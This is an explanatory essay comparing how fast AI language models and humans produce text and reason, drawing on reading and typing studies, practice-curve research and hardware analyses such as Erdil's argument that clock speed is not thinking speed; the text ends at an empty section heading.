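# How much faster than humans AI systems could run, and what limits their speed

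## How speed is compared between people and machines

An AI system's speed relative to a person is the time the person takes to do a piece of work divided by the time the system takes to do the same work. Most AI systems that handle language are language models, which are programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Many already produce text faster than anyone can read it. Estimates of how much faster than humans such systems could think range from a few times to a million times. The high estimates are usually based on hardware, since transistors switch far more often per second than neurons fire, while the low ones are usually based on how long it takes to complete a piece of work. Comparing these estimates requires fixed units for the machine's speed, a stated reference rate for the person, and a task that both can do.

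### Units for the machine

A language model reads and writes *tokens*. A token is about three quarters of an English word, because common words are single tokens and rarer ones break into several. The model consists of *weights*, the numbers it acquired in training, and one run of the whole model is a *forward pass*. A forward pass normally produces one new token. The program adds that token to the text and runs the model again, so a 150-word paragraph takes about 200 passes in a row. Many models also write a *chain of thought*, intermediate text that works through the problem before the answer. Every token in it also takes a forward pass, though the user may never see it.

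*Latency* is the time one step takes, such as a single forward pass. *Serial speed* is the number of tokens per second in a single stream, where each token depends on those before it. If each pass takes 10 milliseconds and yields one token, the serial speed is 100 tokens per second. *Throughput* is the total number of tokens per second across all the streams a machine serves at once. Throughput matters to a company that sells access to a model because it determines how many customers one machine can serve, while serial speed affects how long each customer waits for an answer.

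A machine running many slow copies of a model can do the work of a large staff, but it cannot match a single fast thinker on a task whose steps must be done in order. Suppose a machine runs a thousand copies, each at 10 tokens per second, for a total throughput of 10,000 tokens per second. If a proof takes 36,000 tokens of reasoning and each step uses the result of the one before, one copy needs an hour. A thousand copies also need an hour, because none of them can start on a later step until the earlier ones are finished. A single copy running at 10,000 tokens per second would finish in 3.6 seconds. On a thousand separate proofs of that length, both machines would take an hour.

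People also process some information in parallel and some serially. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that the human senses take in about a billion bits per second, which millions of cells handle in parallel, while deliberate thought proceeds one step at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine candidate moves one after another. Human rates for reading, speaking and thinking are therefore serial speeds and should be compared with a machine's serial speed.

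### Reference rates for people

Psychologists have measured silent reading more thoroughly than any other rate on the list. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute and fiction at 260. The longer words in non-fiction account for the difference. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words per minute. Textbooks often give 300 as the norm, but several of the studies behind that number used short or easy passages, and longer or harder tests gave lower rates.

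The limit on reading speed is more likely to come from understanding language than from the eye, though the eye may contribute. A rough calculation that Brysbaert cites assumes about four fixations per second, with some seven letters clearly legible at each. That makes 1,680 letters per minute, or 280 words at six characters each, counting the space. Listening has a similar limit, even though it doesn't depend on eye movements. *A Lingering Question Addressed*, a study that compares reading and listening rates, reports that several experiments found comprehension of speech stays good up to about 275 words per minute.

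Speaking is slower than either. Audiobook narrators speak 140 to 180 words per minute, and adults reading aloud average 183 in Brysbaert's analysis.

The largest typing dataset comes from Dhakal, Feit and colleagues' *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018), in which 168,960 volunteers each copied 15 English sentences. They averaged 52 words per minute, counting every five characters as a word. The fastest tenth typed above about 78 words per minute and the slowest tenth below about 26. Aalto University's *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes* reports that some passed 120. The volunteers were users of a commercial typing-test site, and 72% had taken a typing course, so they are not a random sample of the public. Composing text also requires deciding what to write, so their copying speed is better treated as an upper limit on writing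 speed than as a measure of it. Practice raises these speeds, but usually by a small factor once a person is competent.

The speed of human thought matters most for the comparison, but it has the weakest evidence. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt uses 380 words per minute in his forecasts of model speed. He takes this number from a study of inner speech and prefers it because it is close to his figures for reading (300) and listening (about 400). Newer figures for reading and listening are lower, between 238 and 275, so they give less support to the 380 estimate.

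The figure of 380 words per minute comes from *The Rate of Inner Speech* (Korba, 1990), in which people solved verbal problems silently while electrodes recorded the faint activity of their speech muscles. Afterwards they reported the clipped inner speech they had used, then expanded it into a full statement of how they had solved the problem. The 380 figure is based on the clipped version. Saying the full statements aloud in the same time would have required more than 4,000 words per minute. A blog post titled *Inner speech can clock in at 4000 words per minute* wrongly presents this as the speed of the inner voice. Someone who thinks "not Tuesday, dentist" has had three words in mind, even if it takes thirty to explain the thought to a colleague.

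A later experiment supports the lower reading. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, asked 20 adults to produce whole sentences silently and aloud, timing themselves with key presses. The silent sentences were only slightly faster. The sample is small, and the researchers want the self-timing checked against physical measurements, but the timing error would have to be enormous for the true rate to be 4,000 words per minute. Words per minute is also a poor proxy for the speed of thought in some people. Nedergaard and Lupyan report that the experience of inner speech varies among adults from near constant to nonexistent. Their participants with little inner speech were clearly thinking, although they did worse on a verbal memory task and had more trouble judging rhymes.

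Zheng and Meister measure human speed in bits of information per second instead of words. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. A typist at 120 words per minute produces 10 characters per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Speech at 160 words per minute gives 13. Tasks that don't depend on moving the fingers or tongue give similar rates. In one memory sport, contestants memorize the order of a shuffled deck of cards. A record holder took 12.74 seconds to look through the deck, a rate of about 18 bits per second. In blindfolded speedcubing, the player inspects a Rubik's cube before solving it unseen, and takes in about 12 bits per second during the inspection.

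The figure of about 10 bits per second is a rough estimate. The rates that Zheng and Meister collect run from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with reading at 28 to 45. They count only activities with a criterion of success, which excludes some activities, such as dancing. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the result "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could push the rate much higher. Leaving out those processes would be a serious gap in a comparison with robots, but it matters less in a comparison with a program that writes text.

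### One model, many multiples

At three quarters of a word per token, a model with a serial speed of 100 tokens per second writes 75 words per second, or 4,500 per minute. Multiplying any serial speed in tokens per second by 45 gives words per minute, and dividing that by the human rate gives how many times faster the model is than a person.

| Human reference rate | Words per minute | Model at 100 tokens per second |
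|---|---|---|
| Copy-typing, average (Dhakal and colleagues) | 52 | 87 times as fast |
| 10 bits per second, as English text (Zheng and Meister) | 120 | 38 times |
| Speech, comfortable narration (Zheng and Meister) | 160 | 28 times |
| Silent reading, non-fiction (Brysbaert) | 238 | 19 times |
| Silent reading, fiction (Brysbaert) | 260 | 17 times |
| Clipped inner speech (Steinhardt's choice) | 380 | 12 times |
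| Thoughts expanded into full statements (Korba) | over 4,000 | 1.1 times at most |

Depending on the comparison, the same machine is 87 times as fast as a person or barely faster. The row in bits adds no independent evidence, because converting it back into English text gives the typist's 120 words per minute. The machine's speed in words is also uncertain. Steinhardt suspects that a token is closer to two thirds or even half of a word, which would lower the machine's speed from 4,500 words per minute to 4,000 or 3,000.

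Which row to use depends on what the model's text is for. If the text is the product, as with a letter or a translation, typing and speaking are the natural comparisons, because that is how people produce such text. Reading is a looser match, because it measures how fast a person takes text in, while the model's figure measures how fast it produces text. The choice is harder for reasoning. A chain of thought tends to spell things out in sentences, so it resembles the full statements of Korba's participants more than the fragments that went through their heads. Steinhardt makes a similar point when he says that one word from a language model accomplishes less than one word from a person. On that view, the bottom row is closer to the truth than it first appears. But people who explain their reasoning afterwards may add steps they never took, which would inflate the 4,000. The figure of 380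 is a reasonable convention for rough work, but it doesn't measure how fast people reason.

A chain of thought can also make a model appear slower than a person. If the model writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 60-token answer, the user receives 45 words after about a minute, which is slower than the average typist. But typing tests measure how fast people copy text, and don't include the time they would need to think about an answer.

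### Equal quality and whole jobs

It is safer to time a person and a machine on the same task from start to finish. The *speedup* is then the old time divided by the new time. The results must also meet the same standard, as in research on reading. People can move their eyes over a page at more than 1,000 words per minute, but Brysbaert endorses the finding that they then lose much of the meaning, so this should not count as fast reading. Likewise, a wrong diagnosis that a model returns in two seconds should not count as a fast diagnosis.

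If someone can recognise failures instantly and without effort, the speed comparison can account for a lower success rate. Suppose each attempt by the system is 20 times as fast as a person's, and one attempt in five succeeds, independently of the others. The system then needs five attempts on average, so it is 4 times as fast as a person who always succeeds. Most of that gain disappears if nobody can tell good answers from bad ones without redoing the work. If either the system or the person never succeeds, the speedup is undefined because there are no two completion times to compare.

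The best-known definition in this area also holds quality constant. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Such a system need not have better ideas than a person, but matching people across all intellectual work is a much stricter requirement than producing text quickly.

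Most jobs also contain parts that faster thinking leaves alone, such as waiting for a delivery or for a colleague's reply. The *realised speedup* is the speedup of the whole job with that waiting included. Amdahl's law, which carries the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl, relates it to the speedup of the thinking:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here S is the speedup of the whole job, p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is the speedup of that part. If the original job takes one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p, and the accelerated part now takes p/s. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, and S is 1 divided by that total. However large s becomes, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p).

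A ten-hour job with nine hours of thinking and one of waiting has p = 0.9. If the thinking goes 100 times as fast, the nine hours shrink to 5.4 minutes, the job takes a little over 65 minutes, and S is about 9.2. Infinitely fast thinking would raise S to 10. The law also makes the choice of reference rate less important. With s = 12, from the inner-speech row of the table, the job goes 5.7 times as fast; with s = 87, from the typing row, it goes 9.1 times as fast. A sevenfold difference between estimates of thinking speed therefore changes the job's total time by a factor of 1.6.

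## How much faster training makes a person

A fair guess is that years of repeating the same task make an already competent person two or three times as fast. Shorter training usually gives a competent person much less. Beginners gain more because they start so slow. In 1899 the psychologists Bryan and Harter published the first formal study of a learning curve, which found that Morse code operators were four or five times as productive after ten months' experience (Jovanovic 1995). Those operators could not expect another fivefold gain from the next ten months.

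### The practice curve

The *practice curve* relates the time a task takes to the amount of practice a person has had. Newell and Rosenbloom (1981), in *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice*, collected examples from many kinds of task and argued that a power law describes them all:

T = aN^(−b)

In the power law of practice, T = aN^(−b), T is the time the task takes on the Nth attempt, a is the time of the first attempt, and b determines how steeply the time falls. Pirolli (1985) puts b between 0 and 1. The curve is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, which means that every doubling of practice cuts the time by the same percentage, about 19% if b = 0.3. A beginner gets that cut by the second attempt, while someone who has already made a thousand attempts needs a thousand more. Newell and Rosenbloom apply the law to times at roughly constant accuracy, because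 people can usually go faster if they accept more mistakes.

To become s times as fast, a person needs k times as much practice, where k = s^(1/b). The table gives k for three values of b.

| b | Twice as fast | Three times | Ten times | A hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 | 243 | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 | 2,150 | 4.6 million |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 | 100 | 10,000 |

With b = 0.3, halving the time takes about ten times as much practice, and a hundredfold speedup takes about 4.6 million times as much. Someone who has already done the task 1,000 times would need 4.6 billion repetitions, which would take 147 years at one per second, day and night. At b = 0.5, the same person would need only 10 million repetitions. A factory worker might manage that many, but the formula can't hold that far for physical work, because it implies that a worker who once took a minute to finish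 a part would do it in 0.6 seconds.

The gain over a working life is more modest. Suppose a worker does a task 100,000 times a year for forty years. She ends with forty times the practice she had after the first year, and with b = 0.3 she is three times as fast as she was then. If she works fixed hours instead, she does more repetitions each year as she speeds up, and she ends about 4.9 times as fast. Both figures assume that the job never changes and that the curve never flattens.

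The value of 0.3 is close to a well-known industrial figure. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, describes a recurring slope of about 80% in the manufacture of fighters, bombers and transport planes. Each time the number of planes built doubled, the labour per plane fell to about 80% of what it had been, which corresponds to b = 0.32. On that curve the hundredth plane takes 23% of the labour of the first, a speedup of 4.4. But a factory also improves its tools and planning over time, so this speedup is larger than one worker would get from practice alone. Hirschmann also reports that the curve is steeper for operations paced by people than for those paced by machines, and that three quarters of the direct labour on an airframe was assembly.

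The most famous practice data come from cigar makers whom the psychologist E. R. F. W. Crossman described in 1959. Rosenbaum and Janczyk (2019), in *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*, checked his article and thesis and found that the workers were ten women who operated cigar-making machines, though popular accounts sometimes describe a single cigar roller in Cuba. Times were still falling, but only slightly, among women who had made more than ten million cigars. The women differed in experience, so the curve partly compares different workers. If slow workers tended to leave the factory, the veterans would look faster even without any learning.

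### Whether the gains run out

Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000), in *The Power Law Repealed*, objected that the support for the power law came from averages over many people. They fitted curves to 7,910 series of practice times from 475 people. In every set of data that had not gone through averaging, an exponential curve fitted better:

T = ae^(−bN) + c

In this formula, c is the minimum time, which no amount of practice can reduce, and a and b stand for different quantities than in the power law. Each attempt cuts the time above c by the same fraction, whereas in a power law without a minimum time, that fraction shrinks as practice goes on.

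Averaging across people can make the exponential pattern look like a power law. Suppose two people each start with 10 seconds of avoidable time. One of them halves it every 10 attempts, the other every 100. Over the first ten attempts, their average falls from 10 seconds to about 7.2, a drop of 28%. Between attempts 100 and 110, it falls only from 2.5 to 2.3 seconds, a drop of 7%, because the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain. The average makes learning appear to slow down, even though each person's avoidable time shrinks by a constant percentage per attempt.

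The minimum time, c, affects the size of the gains more than the choice of curve does. If a task takes 10 seconds at first and c is 4 seconds, practice can make a person at most 2.5 times as fast. Rosenbaum and Janczyk also include a constant c in the power law, so it can have the same limit on speedup and just approach it more slowly. Judging by the cigar makers, the minimum may take very long to reach in some jobs, but their case isn't evidence that the late gains are large.

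Neither formula covers every case. Both assume that improvement is fastest at the start, but Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, point out that this is sometimes clearly wrong. They added a delay to allow for a slow period before the main improvement, and their evaluation favoured this delayed exponential for most of the types of task they examined. People also switch abruptly to a better strategy, as when a child stops counting on her fingers and starts remembering sums. Anglim (2011), in *Strategies in Skill Acquisition*, tried to reconcile such jumps with smooth curves, and wrote that more than a century of research had produced no wholly satisfactory account of how task time changes with practice.

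### Gains for beginners and for competent people

The gain measured in a training study depends more on the baseline than on almost anything else. Anderson (1982) estimates that becoming reasonably proficient at any significant cognitive skill takes at least 100 hours of learning and practice, so a researcher who starts timing people in their first hour will record a much larger gain than one who starts in their hundredth.

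Most adults are far past that point in typing. In Dhakal and colleagues' sample, the fastest tenth typed at least 1.5 times as fast as the average, and the few who passed 120 words per minute were at least 2.3 times as fast. Some of these differences between people may come from talent or from the work they do, so they are a loose guide to how much a typist could gain from practice. Volunteers who had taken a typing course typed at about the same speed as those who had not. Fast typists often pressed the next key before releasing the last one, so part of their advantage comes from overlapping their movements.

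Teachers of speed reading have long promised larger gains. In *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, Rayner, Schotter and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research and concluded that readers are unlikely to double or triple their speed, from about 250 words per minute to between 500 and 750, and still understand a text as well. In one experiment they discuss, graduates of a speed-reading course read at roughly 700 words per minute. Untrained people who skimmed the same texts were nearly as fast. Both groups understood less than people who read normally, and the graduates did better than the skimmers mostly on the gist of easy passages. The course seems to have taught people to skim somewhat better, which is useful when they only need the gist but is hardly a speedup at equal quality. Rayner and colleagues recommend more reading and a larger vocabulary, which fits Brysbaert's view that understanding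 language limits reading speed more than the eye does.

Video games give a small gain across a wider range of tasks. *Increasing Speed of Processing With Action Video Games* (Dye, Green and Bavelier, 2009) compared regular players of action games with non-players on many laboratory tasks. The players took roughly a tenth less time and made no more errors. Quick people may be more likely to enjoy fast games, so this comparison alone doesn't show that playing made them faster. The paper also examined training experiments in which non-players practised either an action game or a slower one, and the action group gained more speed. Even if games caused the whole difference between players and non-players, the speedup would be only about 1.1 times.

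Training can also help people do two things at once. Dux, Tombu and colleagues (2009) had seven people practise two simple tasks for two weeks, and scanned their brains during that period. In one task they chose a finger movement to match a picture, and in the other a spoken response to match a sound. Doing both together slowed them considerably at first and hardly at all by the end. The scans suggested that a region of the prefrontal cortex still handled both choices, but finished each one sooner. Doing two tasks at once instead of in turn can at best halve the total time, and only if the tasks are equally long and overlap completely.

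| Skill | Starting level | Training or comparison | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse code (Bryan and Harter, in Jovanovic) | Beginner | Ten months' experience | 4 to 5 |
| Aircraft labour, calculated from an 80% curve (Hirschmann) | First plane, whole factory | Hundredth plane | 4.4 |
| Two simple tasks at once (Dux and colleagues) | New to the pair | Two weeks | At most about 2 |
| Any repeated task, calculated with b = 0.3 | One year's experience | 39 more years | 3 to 4.9 |
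| Copy-typing (Dhakal and colleagues) | Average typist | Lower edge of the fastest tenth | 1.5 |
| Laboratory responses (Dye and colleagues) | Ordinary adult | Regular action gaming | About 1.1 |
| Reading with full comprehension (Rayner and colleagues) | Ordinary adult | Speed-reading course | Little or none |

The measured speedups for people who are already competent are all less than twofold. The figure of three or more comes from extending a formula over a whole career, and few researchers follow anyone for that long. A factor of two or three is therefore a generous estimate for further practice of an ordinary skill. It is too low for someone starting from nothing, and for a few skills in which people seem to have exceeded a human limit.

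### Digit span, stenography and chess

The best-known of these is memory for digits. Most people can repeat about seven random digits after hearing them once. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, trained one student for more than 230 hours over about a year and a half. They read him digits at one per second, making the next list one digit longer when he repeated a list correctly and one digit shorter when he failed. The number of digits he could repeat rose from 7 to 79.

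The student, a keen runner, remembered groups of digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Groups that didn't work as times became ages or dates. He then arranged the groups into larger groups so that he could retrieve them in order. When the experimenters switched from digits to letters, his span dropped back to about six. Training had therefore given him a code for digits rather than a larger short-term memory, which would have helped him remember letters too. Although he recalled 11 times as many digits, the experimenters kept the pace at one per second throughout, so the result doesn't show that he thought 11 times as fast.

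Stenographers do gain speed through training. The main professional association of American court reporters requires 225 words per minute for testimony in its basic certificate, which is 4.3 times the average for copy-typing. A stenographer presses several keys at once on a special keyboard, and each stroke stands for a syllable, a word or a whole phrase. If a word takes one and a half strokes on average, 225 words per minute requires 5.6 strokes per second, which is fewer than the 6.5 keystrokes per second of a typist at 78 words per minute. Most of the stenographer's advantage comes from the keyboard and the code, though learning them takes years of practice.

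Chess masters can often see a good move almost at once where a beginner searches for minutes. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage disappeared. He had done better on the real position because he knew many common arrangements and could take in several pieces as one familiar pattern, not because he had a better memory for pieces on a board.

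A single speedup for chess would be misleading, because a master may be hundreds of times as fast as a beginner in a position he knows but only slightly faster in one where he has to calculate. In positions where the beginner would never find the move, the ratio is undefined.

### Better methods and faster hardware

In all three cases, people found a better way to do the task, and their neurons need not have become faster. Ericsson (1994) describes a theory, going back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, in which the mind's elementary processes and basic capacities stay intact as a person acquires a skill, and outstanding performance comes from added knowledge and skill. Ericsson (2006) also says that deliberate practice, which aims at improvement, changes the structure of the mechanisms behind expert performance. Both can be true if the new structure consists of better ways to use the old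 capacities.

Suppose a beginner takes 3 seconds to solve a problem in ten mental steps of 0.3 seconds each. With practice she learns to solve it in four steps, or 1.2 seconds, which is 2.5 times as fast. A brain that ran ten times as fast would cut the original 3 seconds to 0.3 without any practice, and it would also solve unfamiliar problems ten times as fast. The two gains multiply, so with both, the problem would take 0.12 seconds, 25 times as fast as at first.

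Faster hardware should help with everything that depends on thinking, whereas a better method helps with the tasks it fits. The memory student had trouble with letters and the chess master with random boards, which clearly suggests that they had learned better methods. The video-game results are less clear because the players were faster on tasks that differed from the games, but a general gain of a tenth is very small compared with what people can gain on a single task.

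*Learning by Chunking* (Rosenbloom and Newell, 1982) describes a computer model whose performance improves with practice although none of its basic steps gets faster. The model performs a task that the psychologist Robert Seibel had given to people. Each of ten lights has a matching button, and the person presses the buttons for the lights that are on. At least one light is always on, which leaves 1,023 possible combinations. In Seibel's data, response times fell according to a power law over more than 75,000 trials.

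The model first treats each light as a separate pattern. When it processes two patterns in a row, it can store them as a single *chunk*, which it can later join to others. A trial takes 13 cycles of the program plus 31 for each pattern used. A combination that requires five patterns therefore takes 168 cycles, but only 44 once the model has stored the whole combination as one chunk. That makes the response 3.8 times as fast, though each cycle takes as long as before. The gains slow down because large chunks are useful less often. A particular light is on in about half of the trials, while a particular arrangement of all ten comes up once in 1,023.

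Rosenbloom and Newell simulated 72,633 trials and got a power law, but the result is weaker evidence than one might expect from so many trials. They ran the full model for only nine trials, with five lights, and used a faster approximation for the rest. They also had to set the chance of learning a chunk at 1% per opportunity, because otherwise the model would have mastered the whole task too quickly. The simulation shows that chunking can produce the human curve, but not that people learn this way.

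Other mechanisms can produce similar curves. In Anderson's theory, practice merges several mental steps into one and builds in facts that the person previously had to recall. Crossman thought that workers improve by trying random variations and keeping the faster ones. As the current method gets better, a random variation is less likely to beat it, so improvements become rarer and smaller. Rosenbaum and Janczyk ran 2,000 simulations of this kind of search, each with 2,000 trials. Improvements came mostly in the early trials, and a power curve and an exponential curve each accounted for more than 99% of the variation in their timing. The shape of a practice curve is therefore poor evidence for any one mechanism, but these mechanisms all make people faster without making their neurons faster.

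Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, attributes expertise in decisions more complex than pressing buttons to having the right *mental representations*. These are the structures in the mind that correspond to things, situations or ideas. Novices have to reason through their options and often do badly because they don't know which facts matter. Experts recognise the kind of situation they are in, so they know what to aim for, what to watch, what will probably happen next and how people usually respond.

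Sotala takes this sequence from the psychologist Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions. A firefighter who recognises a typical garage fire can act without comparing several plans. If she has to lift someone out of an awkward spot and doesn't recognise the situation, she has to imagine where each strap of a harness would go and whether it would hurt the person. Klein estimates that people, including experts, can handle only about three causal factors and six changes of state in such a mental simulation.

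People need feedback as well as repetition to build good representations. Sotala cites research in which weather forecasters perform well and intelligence analysts perform badly. Forecasters face the same kind of question repeatedly and soon learn the answer, while analysts work on cases that may be unique and often never learn whether their judgement was correct. He also cites a meta-analysis in which practice contributed more to performance in more predictable activities. How much people improve with practice therefore depends on the job as well as the person, and someone in a field with poor feedback may repeat the same mistakes for years.

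Sotala's explanation fits the chess and memory results well, but it comes from a review of other people's research, and Sotala doesn't estimate how much time recognition saves. The explanation also concerns the quality of decisions more than their speed. Sotala expects AI systems to depend on learned representations too. If so, faster hardware would speed up a poorly trained system's decisions without improving them.

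### What biology fixes

Training leaves the basic parts of the nervous system in place. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres per second, and the slowest at about 1. Along fast fibres, a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel a metre from the brain to the hand. Each chemical synapse, the usual junction between two neurons, adds a delay of about half a millisecond or more while one cell releases a chemical and the next responds. Practice may thicken the insulation around some fibres, which would speed up their signals a little, but the fastest fibres already have thick insulation.

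Choosing a response takes much longer than a signal takes to cross a single synapse. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people take longer to choose when they have more options. According to the Hick–Hyman law, which Rosenbaum and Janczyk describe, each doubling of the options adds the same amount of time. Practice can reduce this added time for familiar signals, as in Seibel's task, where people learn to respond to whole combinations of lights.

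People also have trouble making two choices at once. If a tone and a picture arrive 50 milliseconds apart and each calls for a different response, the second response usually comes late. The standard explanation is that people can perceive one signal while responding to another, but can choose only one response at a time. If each choice takes 150 milliseconds, the second has to wait 100 milliseconds. In a study by Dux and colleagues, practice almost eliminated this delay for the trained pair of tasks, apparently because each choice took less time. This doesn't show that participants could make unfamiliar choices in parallel.

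Amdahl's law also applies within a single reaction. Suppose a response takes 250 milliseconds, of which the senses, nerves and muscles take 100. Even if practice made the choice instantaneous, the response would be only 2.5 times as fast. The false-start rule in athletics is based on a similar limit. A start is false if a sprinter reacts within 100 milliseconds of the gun, on the assumption that nobody can hear it and respond sooner. Some laboratory measurements suggest the true limit is slightly lower, but even sprinters who have trained for years usually take longer than 100 milliseconds.

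## From clock speed to token speed: arithmetic and memory

Computer chips have none of these biological delays, and the highest estimates of machine speed start from that difference. Most neurons fire between once and a few hundred times per second. Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* puts the maximum at about 1,000. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most language models have clocks that tick about a billion times per second, and their circuits can take a new step at every tick. Dividing a billion by 1,000 gives a machine speed a million times the brain's. Dividing it by 100, a more ordinary rate for a busy neuron, gives ten million times.

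Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the higher figure. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, digital minds would have components ten million times as fast as neurons, with communication between them about two million times as fast. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more cautious estimate. It allows a thousand transistor operations for the work of one neural spike and still concludes that AIs could think 10,000 times as fast as people.

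A thousand may be too few, since a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 20,000 transistors (5,000 logic gates with four transistors each). But most of them switch in parallel, so the delay depends on the longest chain of transistors that must switch one after another, which is much shorter. The supplement also presents the comparison as a lower bound on what is physically possible, which is different from how fast today's AI systems think.

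### From a clock tick to a token

Erdil (2024) objects in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that a GPU does nothing useful in a single tick. His example is Nvidia's A100, a chip introduced in 2020 whose clock ticks up to 1.41 billion times per second. A model's weights form large tables of numbers called matrices, and a forward pass is mostly multiplication by one matrix after another.

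Before the chip can multiply anything, it has to fetch the numbers from a cache, a small store on the chip. The nearest cache takes about 30 ticks to respond, and the next one takes 200 to 350. Starting a program on the chip adds more delay, so even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds. Only a large multiplication keeps most of the chip's circuits busy, and that takes at least about 100 microseconds. Erdil assumes a model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer, where each multiplication needs the result of the one before. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds per token, so the model produces 50 tokens per second.

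| Event on an A100 | Time | Clock ticks |
|---|---|---|
| One tick | 0.7 nanoseconds | 1 |
| Fetching from the nearest cache | 21 nanoseconds | 30 |
| Fetching from the next cache | 140 to 250 nanoseconds | 200 to 350 |
| Smallest matrix multiplication | 4.5 microseconds | 6,300 |
| Efficient matrix multiplication | 100 microseconds | 141,000 |
| 200 of these in series, for one token | 20 milliseconds | 28 million |

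If each of the 200 matrix multiplications took one clock tick, the model would produce 7 million tokens per second. Erdil's estimate is 140,000 times lower. At that rate, each multiplication step takes 100 microseconds, only five times shorter than the half-millisecond delay at a synapse, though a matrix multiplication does far more work than a synapse.

Human thought is also much slower than its components, and Zheng and Meister treat the contrast between fast neurons and slow behaviour as an unsolved puzzle. But the gap is far larger for the machine. At Brysbaert's rate for non-fiction, a person reads a word in about 250 milliseconds, or 25 firing intervals of a neuron that fires 100 times per second. Erdil's model writes a word in 27 milliseconds, or 38 million clock ticks. The machine's components are ten million times faster than neurons, but it writes words only about nine times faster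 than a person reads them.

Erdil describes 50 tokens per second as not far from human reading speed, which understates this ninefold difference. His 100 microseconds is the time for a multiplication that uses the chip efficiently, and a company willing to waste some of the chip's capacity could go faster. At 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow 1,100 tokens per second, but only for a model with very small matrices. However, his count of two multiplications per layer is low, because it assumes a design that runs two parts of each layer in parallel. A conventional layer has four multiplications in series. His estimate of 20 milliseconds per token is reasonable for an efficient service on a 2020 chip, but it isn't a physical limit.

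### Dedicated circuits and finished tasks

A GPU reuses a fixed number of multiplying circuits for one group of weights after another, whereas each synapse in the brain is a separate physical connection. In the comments on Erdil's post, an AI chip engineer suggests building a machine like the brain, with a separate multiplying circuit for each of a model's 175 billion weights. The engineer estimates that this machine would need about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100, the successor to the A100, and would run one to two million times as fast as the brain.

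*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a survey of AI chips, puts the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $30,000. At that price, the chips for one such machine would cost roughly $8 billion to $9 billion.

Erdil answers that the speed of light would limit a machine this large. He imagines a network with 10^15 multiplying circuits, roughly one for each synapse in a brain, on a single piece of silicon covering about 2 square kilometres. Light takes more than 3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so the whole machine could run at only about 300,000 cycles per second. The engineer replies that designers would use thousands of separate chips with optical links between them, and each chip could keep its fast clock. Erdil points out that the signals would still have to cover the distance, so the delay per token would be similar.

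Physics allows much higher speeds than today's. Another commenter notes that multiplying two matrices takes few sequential steps if enough circuits work in parallel. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, all the individual multiplications can happen at once, and 13 rounds of addition then combine the results, because each round halves the number of terms. At a nanosecond for each of these 14 steps, 200 matrix multiplications in sequence would take 2.8 microseconds, which corresponds to about 360,000 tokens per second. A real machine would be slower, because this estimate leaves out the time signals spend in the wires.

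The engineer also explains that companies don't build such machines because they earn more from the same silicon and electricity when many users share the circuits and each is served more slowly. The clock-speed argument is therefore a fair guide to what someone with an unlimited budget might eventually build, but a very poor guide to how fast existing systems run.

Other replies ignore the hardware and compare finished work. One commenter claims that whenever an AI system has managed a task, it has done it far faster than people. Another puts language models at 10 to 100 times human speed on the tasks that both can do. Erdil's counterexample is chess in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it was a supercomputer. Chess programs on ordinary computers were rated 2400 to 2500, well below Kasparov. Erdil argues that these programs would have matched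 the best players if given orders of magnitude more time per move, which means that for a while an ordinary computer could play at the top human level only by being much slower than a human.

One critic points to correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move. People used the extra time better than programs did, because they analysed the most important lines deeply while programs spread their effort over too many. The critic adds that a home computer of the time might have had 16 megabytes of memory and would have run out before it could use the extra hours. The memory objection is a real difficulty for Erdil, who cites no match that tested his claim. The comparison with people is a weaker objection, because in his example only the machine gets more time.

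But the counterexample is trivial if the machine has unlimited time, because a program that searched every possible continuation would play perfect chess, although it would need longer than the age of the universe. Erdil's case is more interesting because the slowdown he has in mind is much smaller, and faster computers removed it within years.

Improving a language model's quality can also make it slower. Erdil notes that GPT-4 took longer per token than the weaker GPT-3.5. A system may therefore be much faster than a person on easy tasks but slower on the hardest ones it can do, especially if those require searching through many possible answers.

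### Counting operations instead

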